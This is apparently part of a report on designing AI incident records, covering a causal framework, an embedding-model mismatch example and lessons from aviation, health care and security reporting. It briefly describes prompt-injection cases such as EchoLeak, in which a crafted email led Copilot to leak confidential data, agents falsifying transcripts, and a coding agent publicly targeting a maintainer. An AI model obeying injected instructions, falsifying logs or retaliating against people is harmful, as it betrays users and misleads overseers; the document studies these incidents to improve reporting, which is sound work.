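### A framework for incidents with AI agents

The three kinds of information describe what happened, but an investigator still has to work out why. Ezell and colleagues set out possible causes and the evidence needed to test them. They borrow from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from an organisation's practices to one person's mistake. Their framework divides the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

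*System factors* are fixed before anyone uses the agent. They include the training data and human feedback, the training method, the system prompt and the *scaffolding*, which is the code that passes information between the model, the user and the tools.

*Contextual factors* depend on the situation and concern the task, the tools and the information. For example, a customer-service agent normally looks up a person's orders before giving advice. If the order service limits how often the agent can query it, the agent may sometimes give general advice instead.

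*Cognitive errors* are faults in how the agent handles a task, which Ezell and colleagues divide into observation, understanding, decision-making and action. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to add payments to a website. It may overlook existing code (observation) or miss that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly (understanding). It may build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making) or forget to handle errors (action). Ezell and colleagues stress that these labels describe behaviour and don't imply a human-like mind.

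System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead to harm. One incident can involve all three groups, so there may be more than one way to fix the problem. For example, if a web page contains hidden instructions that make an agent send out private data, the developer could filter the agent's input better, and the company using the agent could block such pages.

The labels can also distinguish incidents that look alike. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents with the same self-driving vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A database that records only the type of harm and a broad technical cause might classify both the same way.

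To find out which factors apply, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Some of this is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in the incident report from what companies should keep in case investigators ask for it:

| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers |
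| System documentation | Links to public documents; exact versions of the model and system; harmless settings | Details of training and components; a log of changes for each version |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version and abilities; how to use it; what access it requires; what user data it collects | What the agent tried to do; what the tool returned; how the agent got access; any errors; the tool's state before, during and after |

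For serious incidents, they also want developers to give investigators secure access to the system itself, so that they can run the incident again.

A richer record could describe the structure of an incident, such as "the summariser removed the unit from the patient's weight before sending it to the dosing model". The actual message, with the patient's name and notes, could stay in the clinic's files under a reference number. Other clinics could then learn about the fault without seeing anyone's medical data.

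Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a case in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. The public accounts point to a system factor, because Copilot's scaffolding didn't block the hidden instructions or the leak, and a contextual factor, because Copilot could read an inbox that an attacker could email. The cognitive error remains unclear. Copilot may have failed to separate the attacker's instructions from the user's, which could be addressed, for example, by marking text from outside the company more clearly. Or it may have identified the instructions as malicious and followed them anyway, in which case a repair might be to train the model to refuse them.

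Logs of the model's reasoning could help decide between them, although Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer. EchoLeak shows which information public accounts lack, but not whether investigators would reach the right explanation with it, because Ezell and colleagues also had only the public accounts.

The framework fits one agent and its surroundings better than a chain of equals. An analyst who started from the dosing model would probably classify the weight without a unit as poor-quality information, which is a contextual factor. An analyst who started from the whole assistant might treat the summariser as scaffolding, which is a system factor. Ezell and colleagues accept that these groups overlap and advise analysts to choose whichever helps them find a repair. That is sensible for a single investigation, but in a database,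 the total for each label would depend on which analysts classified the incidents. Both analysts would record the same sender, receiver and missing unit if the database had a row for them.

### Connecting reports, and marking what nobody knows

When several organisations are involved, each can fill in only part of the record, so their reports need a common reference. The ID in the template by Sidhu and colleagues links successive reports from the same reporter. If the clinic and its two suppliers all reported the overdose, the authority could also give the three series of reports a shared incident number.

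The companies would also need to find the same request in their own logs. OpenTelemetry can pass a request's trace ID from one service to the next. The clinic could then report that request 8841 arrived with the number 154 and no unit, and the summariser's supplier could look up request 8841 and report that its software had received "154 lb". It would take both reports to show where the unit disappeared. Without a shared ID, the supplier would have to search by time, and the two companies' clocks might differ.

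Singh and colleagues expect provenance records to stay with the organisations that made them, because the records can be large and sensitive. An authority could keep a short index of which organisation holds which records, and ask them for details when an incident seems serious enough.

Each entry should also show how reliable it is. A richer record could apply Sidhu and colleagues' labels (known, estimated or unknown) to every step. It should also give each entry's source, because a company may be as confident about something it guessed as about something it copied from a log. Wang and colleagues describe two useful labels, one for how a trace record was produced and another for how well it is protected against later changes. They found reports of such protection for few of the systems they reviewed. Sidhu and colleagues want companies to store logs so that unauthorised changes can be detected.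 That would help after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which agents falsified parts of some transcripts, but it wouldn't reveal entries that were false from the start.

Blank fields are ambiguous. If the field for a safety filter is empty, there may have been no filter, or the reporter may not know whether there was one. A filter may also have existed without running, or have run and missed the problem. The record needs a separate value for each of these cases, plus one for information that a company knows but won't share.

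How an analyst treats blank fields can largely determine the result of a count. Suppose a database has 100 incidents. In 10 of them a filter ran and failed, in another 10 there was no filter, and in 80 the field is blank. Reading the blanks as "no filter" gives 90% of incidents without one, while leaving them out gives 50%. The true figure could be anything from 10% to 90%. These numbers are invented, but the Agent Incident Registry has just as large a gap in its information on safeguards.

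*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* lists the publicly available evidence in one column and the evidence an insurer would need before paying a claim in another. In a general incident record, the second column could become a list of questions for the company.

### A worked example: the re-indexing job

Paul and Nandy describe an incident at an unnamed company that can be written up both ways. The company's system answered questions by searching a collection of documents and passing the results to a language model. The search relied on an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

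similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

It is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Comparing a question's vector with a document's makes sense only if the same model, or two models designed to match, produced both. Suppose an old model gives texts about refunds the vector (1, 0) and texts about deliveries (0, 1), and a new model does the reverse. The company converts its documents with the new model but still uses the old one for questions. A question about refunds then gets the vector (1, 0), the same as the documents about deliveries.

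Something like this happened at the company when a scheduled job rebuilt the search index and switched the documents from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 to its text-embedding-3-small. Nobody updated the component that converts questions into vectors. Both models produce vectors of 1,536 numbers by default, so the software could compare them without raising an error. Average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the search kept returning its usual number of documents. The language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained.

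A typical record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Company question-answering assistant |
| Technology | Large language model |
| What happened | The assistant gave wrong answers for nine days |
| Detection | User complaint |
| Suspected cause | Hallucination |

The richer record has a row for each step. "Reported" means that Paul and Nandy state the row's main facts, and "inferred" means that those facts follow from the account.

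| Step | Data flow | Control flow | Mechanism identity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rebuild index | Documents go in; new vectors come out | A schedule started the job | text-embedding-3-small, previously ada-002; who changed it is unknown | Reported |
| 2. Convert question | A question goes in; a vector comes out | Runs for each question | Still text-embedding-ada-002 | Inferred |
| 3. Search | Both kinds of vector go in; irrelevant documents come out; average similarity 0.41, previously 0.78 | Returns a fixed number of documents, even with low scores | Search software and version unknown | Reported |
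| 4. Check relevance | Unknown | No check stopped the documents; whether one existed is unknown | Unknown | Inferred |
| 5. Write answer | Irrelevant documents go in; a fluent wrong answer comes out | Runs after the search | Language model and version unknown | Reported |
| 6. Detect failure | A complaint goes to the company | The complaint started an investigation after nine days | A user | Reported |

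The two records suggest different repairs:

| Source of the idea | Likely repair | Effect the next time someone changes the embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical record | Replace the language model, or tell it to answer only from the documents | The search could fail again in the same way |
| Richer record, mechanism identity | Store the embedding model's name with the index, and reject questions converted by any other model | A mismatch causes a visible error |
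| Richer record, control flow | Make the job update both parts together, and try some test questions before the new index goes live | The job prevents or catches the mismatch |
| Richer record, data flow | Hold back documents with low similarity | Most irrelevant documents don't reach the language model |

The repair from the typical record, a better language model, has some value. A better model might have noticed that the documents didn't answer the question and declined to reply. Users would then have got no answers instead of wrong ones, and somebody would probably have complained sooner, but the search would still have been broken.

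In this case, mechanism identity would help most with the diagnosis. An engineer who saw two different embedding models in the record would immediately suspect a mismatch. The data flow is needed to confirm the suspicion, because a company can safely use two embedding models for separate collections. The problem arose because the same search used vectors from both models.

A record that includes a minimum similarity should also give the embedding model it was set for, because typical scores differ from one model to another. In their test system, Paul and Nandy blocked documents when the average similarity fell below 0.62. That threshold lies between 0.41 and 0.78, so it would have caught this failure as soon as people started asking questions. But if the company later moved both documents and questions to a new model correctly, the same threshold might reject good results.

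The average similarity of 0.41 is a little odd. In 1,536 dimensions, two unrelated directions usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero (the typical size is 1 ÷ √1536 ≈ 0.026), so the average should have been far lower if the two models' vectors had nothing in common. Perhaps the models share some structure, or part of the index kept its old vectors. Paul and Nandy don't explain which documents the average covers, so a careful editor would mark the number as "reported, method unknown".

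The paper opens with a similar incident, in which the quality of a system's answers fell from 0.82 to 0.59, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and nobody noticed for eleven days. Rebuilding the index had changed how the system scaled its vectors, and 40% of the documents it retrieved were irrelevant. The embedding model's name may have stayed the same, in which case only a configuration field would show the change. If both records named the event that started the trouble, a search for "index rebuild" would find the two together. A search for "hallucination" might also find them, but mixed in with every other incident in which a chatbot made something up.

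## Whether richer records would be filled in and used

The company with the mismatched search index could explain nine days of wrong answers because its engineers had investigated them. Most people who write incident records lack the access to do this, and some who have it would rather not put the cause in writing. A longer form could make matters worse if it led fewer people to report incidents.

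### The case for short records

Editors who work from news stories can't fill in a field about a component that no story mentions. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Kevin Paeth and colleagues add that nobody can establish some facts. A developer may not know how a customer adapted its system, the logs may not cover the right step, or somebody may have destroyed or corrupted them. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect gaps even where the law requires companies to report.

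Even a simple field, such as the date of an incident, can be hard to fill in. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. According to Paeth and colleagues, it is unclear when the algorithm first influenced decisions, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care. An editor who can't date the incident is unlikely to be able to date each step inside the system.

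Optional fields also tend to stay blank. By 2024, annotators had applied CSET's harm labels to 214 of AIID's 750 or so incidents, and the GMF labels for technical causes to 188, or about a quarter. CSET meant its labels as a demonstration, and GMF doesn't suit incidents such as deepfakes, where the technology often works as intended. But if only about a quarter of incidents get a few labels, far fewer would probably get a row for every transfer of data.

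Companies have better information and a reason to keep it to themselves. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that anyone who sues over a defective product has to prove harm, and may be able to obtain the company's own records of harm for use in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social-media addiction, while about two thousand other lawsuits awaited the outcome. Engineers need an honest account of causes to prevent the next failure, but that account is also what a plaintiff's lawyer would most like to find. McGregor began work on AIID in 2018 expecting companies and governments to share their incident data, and he writes that this hasn't happened as he had hoped.

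He recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. In the clinic's case, the summariser's supplier could start testing whether its software keeps units. That would protect its own customers, but other suppliers would never learn why the test mattered.

Short records are also easier to compare. CSET warns that uneven data from separate states and industries may be inadequate for statistics, and recommends a standard set of information for every report. People are more likely to fill in five fields consistently than fifty. Paeth and colleagues found that CSET's annotators, working with a limited set of questions, still differed after several rounds of better definitions and examples.

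Older reporting systems in aviation, health care and computer security offer some evidence on how far these arguments hold.

### Aviation: short reports, then selective detail

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. A similar incident had occurred at United Airlines that October. The pilots had reported it to their company, but there was no mechanism for sharing the information with other airlines (NASA, 2021).

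In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which lets pilots, controllers, mechanics and others report unsafe events confidentially. The space agency NASA runs it for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). People who report within ten days can generally avoid a penalty for unintentionally breaking a rule, unless the event involved a crime or an accident. The system had received over two million reports by the end of 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

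Reporters to ASRS write a short account, and expert analysts decide when more detail is worth the effort. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and assign it to broad categories. They group reports about the same event, choose some for detailed coding, and may phone the reporter to clarify a point. They then remove names and destroy the originals. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of reports enter the database.

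Up to 2023, ASRS had issued 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports. One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, a route that aircraft circle while they wait. The FAA found that one of its published charts and the chart its controllers used gave different directions for the same pattern, and promised a correction. This is close to the kind of failure that AI incident records tend to leave out. Someone who looked at either chart alone might have noticed nothing wrong, and the correction depended on a report that connected the two.

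Cases like this are good evidence that a specific detail can lead to a specific repair. They don't show how many accidents ASRS has prevented, because NASA selected the examples and can't order anyone to act on an alert. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about statistics based only on the number of reports.

### Aviation: coded sequences of events

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, also collects much more detailed records of accidents and incidents through a system called ADREP. An investigator breaks an accident into a chain of events, then adds "descriptive factors" for how each event happened and "explanatory factors" for why.

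In *A Human Factors Approach for the Analysis and the Encoding of Aviation* (2005), Pouliquen, Ferrante and colleagues tested whether different people would code the same accident alike. They used a version of the ADREP coding scheme with 493 events, 1,550 descriptive factors and 552 explanatory factors; an earlier version, ADREP 76, had only 88 factors. Three pairs, each with an accident investigator and a human factors specialist, coded ten fairly simple accidents and incidents from published reports.

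The pairs agreed less often on explanatory factors than on events or descriptive factors. Some investigators hadn't checked the definitions, and investigators interpreted reports differently when a human factor was only hinted at. It was also unclear at first whether a chain should show the order of events or which event caused which. After discussion, the pairs agreed on one coding for each case.

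Even experts with a shared list disagree about causes, which is one point in favour of short records. But most of a richer AI record would be closer to an event than to an explanation. Two people with the same log should be able to copy down "The dosing model received 154 without a unit" in the same way, whereas "The summariser was at fault" is an interpretation. A form could therefore keep the sequence and make the explanation optional. The test was small, though, and the pairs worked on light-aircraft cases that somebody had already investigated.

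ADREP's codes have helped investigators describe accidents, but the study doesn't show that the codes prevented any. In one of its examples, a Diamond DA-40 light aircraft lost power during its initial climb. French investigators traced the failure to the design of the fuel system. A service bulletin and an official safety directive followed, and the accident was coded afterwards. Pouliquen and colleagues see more value in coding during an investigation. They write that after a Boeing 737 accident at Tamanrasset in Algeria, coding helped an international team piece together what happened and look for deeper causes. Pouliquen's group had helped develop the method, so they weren't neutral judges.

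Those investigators also had evidence such as flight recorders, radar tracks and witness statements, which editors of AI incident records lack. Pouliquen and colleagues warn that coding from a finished report lowers data quality because the coder isn't the person who knows the case best, and AIID's editors are in a weaker position than such a coder.

Asking for more detail doesn't have to reduce the number of reports. The European Commission reviewed the EU's aviation-reporting law, Regulation 376/2014, after five years and credited it with making reports both more numerous and more complete. The law also protects people who report, although the Commission describes difficulties with "just culture", the principle that people shouldn't be punished for honest mistakes. The Commission was reviewing an EU law, but its finding at least suggests that protection can offset some of the burden of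 a fuller report.

### Health care: many reports, little feedback

Hospital staff often don't report incidents. In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, a survey of healthcare professionals, 77.4% had filed no incident report in the previous 12 months. About 30% said that long and complex forms discouraged them, and 31% cited a lack of feedback. The *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents' experience with and barriers to incident reporting* found that over three-quarters of these doctors in training had experienced a safety incident in the past year, but fewer than half had reported one.

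A review of this research, *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, counted how often studies mentioned each obstacle in the reporting process:

| Obstacle | Mentions, out of 110 |
|---|---|
| Time needed to complete a report | 29 |
| Complexity of the process | 28 |
| Lack of anonymity or confidentiality | 22 |
| Format of the report | 10 |
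| Not having the information to complete it | 3 |

Time and complexity are strong arguments against adding twenty fields to an AI incident form. The low figure for missing information probably wouldn't carry over to AI, because a nurse who gives the wrong drug usually knows which drug it was, but the clinic in the dosing example couldn't see inside its suppliers' software. The counts also reflect only what studies mentioned. To learn how much a shorter form helps, a hospital would have to try a long and a short form and compare the number and usefulness of the reports.

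A shorter form wouldn't fix the lack of feedback. A midwife in *Beyond the report*, a study of maternity services, had often filled in the space for recommendations but couldn't recall ever getting a response. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* describes focus groups with 52 staff at an English mental-health and community-care provider. The staff were frustrated that reports led to so little learning and that they had to retype information already held in other systems. Many believed the main purpose was to find someone to blame.

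These studies concern willingness to report, so they are not evidence that fuller forms made patients safer. They do suggest that people will resent a long form more if nothing happens after they submit it. In the Japanese survey, doctors who had already filed reports were more likely than those who had not to complain about the time reporting took and the lack of visible improvement.

Demanding the same detail for every event would also be wasteful. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and under 1% caused major harm. Harmless events are valuable for learning because they are so common, but a hospital can't reconstruct each one step by step.

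### Computer security: brief identifiers and separate detail

Security researchers name a problem separately from analysing it. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each known software vulnerability a number, with a short description of the flaw and the products it affects. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists general kinds of weakness, such as reading past the end of a block of memory. Someone can therefore register a flaw quickly and leave others to classify it.

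A shared number is particularly useful when many products contain the same part. In 2014 researchers found a serious flaw, called Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Companies whose products included OpenSSL could all cite the flaw's number, CVE-2014-0160, instead of each writing their own analysis. If the faulty summariser had such a number, twelve clinics could each file a short report that mentioned it, and a regulator could immediately connect the reports.

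This is probably the best argument for keeping AI incident records short, but it holds only when the flaw is in one product. The overdose happened only because two suppliers each made a change. Numbering either change alone would not record the combination, so somebody would have to register "weights without units" as a separate problem.

Security analysts have two more detailed formats for recording sequences of events. VERIS provides common terms for who acted in an incident, what they did, which assets they affected and how. Attack Flow, from the non-profit organisation MITRE, shows an attacker's actions in order, along with the conditions that connect them. It can also show whether a step required both of two earlier events or only one, which can't be recorded in the clinic's "root cause" field. A defender can use such a diagram to decide which step to block. But the formats only describe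 attacks, and to show that they prevent any, researchers would have to compare organisations that use them with similar ones that don't.

There is better evidence on whether a duty to report prevents harm. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari (2023) on American laws that require companies to notify state attorneys general of security breaches. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly by deterring unsafe practices. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches. These results bear more on who must report, and when, than on how many fields a report should have.

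McGregor advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, because they have decades of experience with security data and face less opposition to collecting it. The advice is realistic, but following it would leave out most failures of the kind examined here. No attacker caused the clinic's failure, Cloudflare's outage or the decline in Claude's answers.

### Who holds the facts

When several companies run the components, a complete form isn't within any one company's power. In the clinic's case, the necessary facts might be spread out like this:

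| Organisation | What its own records could show | Why it might not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | The model received "154" and the patient received an overdose | The patient's privacy; a possible lawsuit |
| Store's supplier | It switched from kilograms to pounds, and when | Nobody has told it about any harm |
| Summariser's supplier | "154 lb" came in and "154" went out | It might lose customers or face claims |
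| Model's provider | Which version received "154" and what it answered | The request looked like thousands of others |

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found a similar split when they tested rules for deciding which incidents should go to international authorities. They drew up eight criteria and applied them to ten incidents, asking what the evidence would have shown at each point. Five incidents qualified for escalation, two qualified for a lower-level alert, and three warranted no international response.

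The criteria worked well for single, severe events, such as an espionage campaign in which state-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code. They worked less well for harm that accumulated over many small incidents. At its peak, Grok's image generator produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown. A single image might not reach the threshold, so the rules had to treat incidents with the same root cause as a group. If the root cause affects several developers' products, someone needs data from all of them to notice the pattern.

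Gomez and colleagues call the underlying problem *detection asymmetry*. A developer may see the event that starts an incident but not the harm, while the people who see the harm can't see what started it. Developers also have the least incentive to report. Gomez and colleagues see this as an argument for mandatory reporting, since neither side can judge the incident on its own.

Pooling developers' data would still leave some gaps. Intelligence analysts, journalists and outside auditors uncovered a pattern of influence operations by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that even complete data from AI developers wouldn't have revealed it. In another case, a coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on, so nobody could have filled in its mechanism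 identity on a report form.

Gomez and colleagues chose the test's incidents, designed its criteria and judged the results themselves, and they accept that other assessors might decide differently. They were also studying when to escalate an incident, so applying their results to failures between components is partly an inference.

### What stops companies from sharing

Trade secrets are an obstacle, though a narrower one than companies may suggest. Wei and Heim note that developers have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. But to explain the overdose, the summariser's supplier would only have to disclose that the tool received "154 lb" and returned "154", not how it shortens notes. An investigator might need more if the input and output didn't explain the failure.

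Users' privacy limits what a company can share and sometimes what its own engineers can read, as Anthropic found while investigating the faults in Claude. Removing names may not be enough, since a detailed medical note can identify a patient without naming them. A company can avoid most of this problem by reporting the structure of a transfer, as described earlier, and keeping the message in its own files.

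Security is harder to reconcile with detailed reporting. A precise account of how a hidden instruction got past a filter helps other developers close the gap, but it also helps attackers use it. Wei and Heim point out that sharing security vulnerabilities carries risks, while sharing safety hazards is essential for learning. An authority could withhold the exact method until the affected companies had repaired their systems. A report of a missing unit needs no such delay, because it gives an attacker little to copy.

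Logs may also be gone by the time anyone asks for them. Once the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply, the AI Act will require companies to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months would be plenty for a nine-day failure but might be too short for a case like Anthropic's compiler bug, whose history went back about eight months. Companies could keep a history of changes for much longer than users' messages, because it takes up less space and contains little personal data.

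Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep less documentation if they expect it to turn up in court. A law that required very detailed reports could therefore leave investigators with less documentation. Protecting reports from legal discovery can help, at least with individuals. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said this protection would make them more likely to report. But protecting every report would also make it harder for injured people to prove their case.

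Naming another company's component adds a different risk. A clinic that wrote "the summariser removed the unit" would be accusing a supplier of something the clinic hadn't seen happen, and its contract might forbid it to discuss the supplier's product. The clinic could safely write "our model received a weight with no unit", and the supplier could then report what its own software had received and sent. If companies report only their own inputs and outputs, they can file reports without assigning blame, but someone then has to combine the reports.

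### A short first report, with detail later

Wei and Heim suggest that companies might report serious incidents soon after discovering them and add the results of their investigation later. This approach suits failures between components, because the first explanation is often wrong. For example, Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, and OpenAI revised its account of ChatGPT's flattery within days.

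An invented example shows how a short first report could help. Suppose the same summariser causes overdoses at twelve clinics. Half of the clinics would complete a short form that doesn't mention components, and a quarter would complete a long form that does. The short form would bring in six reports, twice as many as the long form, but without the information needed to connect them through the summariser. If the authority used the short form and then phoned three of the six clinics, it would get all six reports and have a good chance of finding the shared component.

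ASRS works similarly, but it has experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics to make the follow-up calls. An authority without such staff might collect thousands of first reports but few follow-ups. Companies also have less reason to finish a report after news coverage fades, so a deadline for the follow-up would matter as much as the deadline for the first report.

### Automatic export from traces

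Software could fill in component versions, times and transfers from a trace. CSET recommends exploring automated collection. Evidence from hospitals supports this, since staff complained about lack of time and about copying information between systems. Automated collection would also avoid some of the disagreements that Pouliquen and colleagues found, because a program copies the same version number every time.

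An ordinary trace doesn't record who was harmed or which checks never started. It may contain private messages, and agents may have falsified parts of it, as some did in the Hugging Face attack. An authority that received complete traces would probably have more data than anyone could read.

Aviation offers a compromise between automatic records and written reports. According to SKYbrary, many American programmes that monitor flight data encourage crews to write a report when the data may have triggered an alert. The crew's explanation of what happened then supplements the recorded figures. An AI company could similarly have a failed check open a draft report, with the versions and the last few steps already filled in, for an employee to complete.

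Having an alert start the draft report would catch the overdose if the clinic had a check for missing units, but it would miss failures that trigger no alert. The company with the mismatched index found out about the problem only from a user, so people would still need an easy way to file reports themselves.

### A trusted body that joins reports

An authority could collect each company's account and match those about the same event. Under the rules in ICAO's *ECCAIRS 2 Workshop Taxonomy / Using E2 Module 4*, the responsible authority puts reports from different people about one aviation occurrence under a single file number.

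Reports of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife show what multiple reporting sources can add. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems captured 91% of such collisions. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that others had filed.

Reports of a bird strike are easy to match because the strike has an obvious time and place. Reports of the clinic's overdose and a supplier's change of units might be weeks apart and have no words in common. The body could match them only if the companies had recorded a shared request number or the name of a shared component.

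Richer records would also depend on companies taking part. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, modelled on ASRS, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the ASRS model would transfer easily to AI, where companies compete fiercely, hardly any workers belong to unions that could help run a scheme, and harm occurs in many industries.

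Confidentiality is also harder for AI. ASRS can remove a pilot's name and still describe the hazard, but a list of components identifies a clinic if no other clinic combines the same store, summariser and model. The body could publish only the type of fault and keep the component names for its own use. However, it couldn't destroy the original reports as ASRS does, because a matching report might arrive months later. Companies would want to know who could obtain those reports in the meantime.

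For the same reason, the body probably shouldn't also punish companies. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine has little reason to volunteer the facts. A regulator could run a separate system for the most serious cases, but separate systems can multiply. In American computer security, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap, and the resulting reports are hard to combine.

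### Independent investigation

CSET recommends an independent agency that would look for the root causes of serious incidents and publish safety recommendations. The American model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can demand evidence but doesn't regulate airlines. Wei and Heim write that the NTSB lets companies and outside experts take part in investigations, and that companies cooperate partly because taking part gives them access to information about the accident.

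Such an agency could compare all the change histories, which no supplier in the clinic's chain can do. It could also choose its own questions, unlike the outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack.

Investigations take a lot of skilled work, however. The outside report on the Hugging Face attack ran to 91 pages, and Pouliquen and colleagues found that even coding simple accidents was time-consuming. An agency could investigate only a small share of AI incidents, and if it chose the ones with the most injuries, it would miss failures that had done little harm so far but affected many products. To find those, it would need many short reports with enough information about components to show when several described the same failure.
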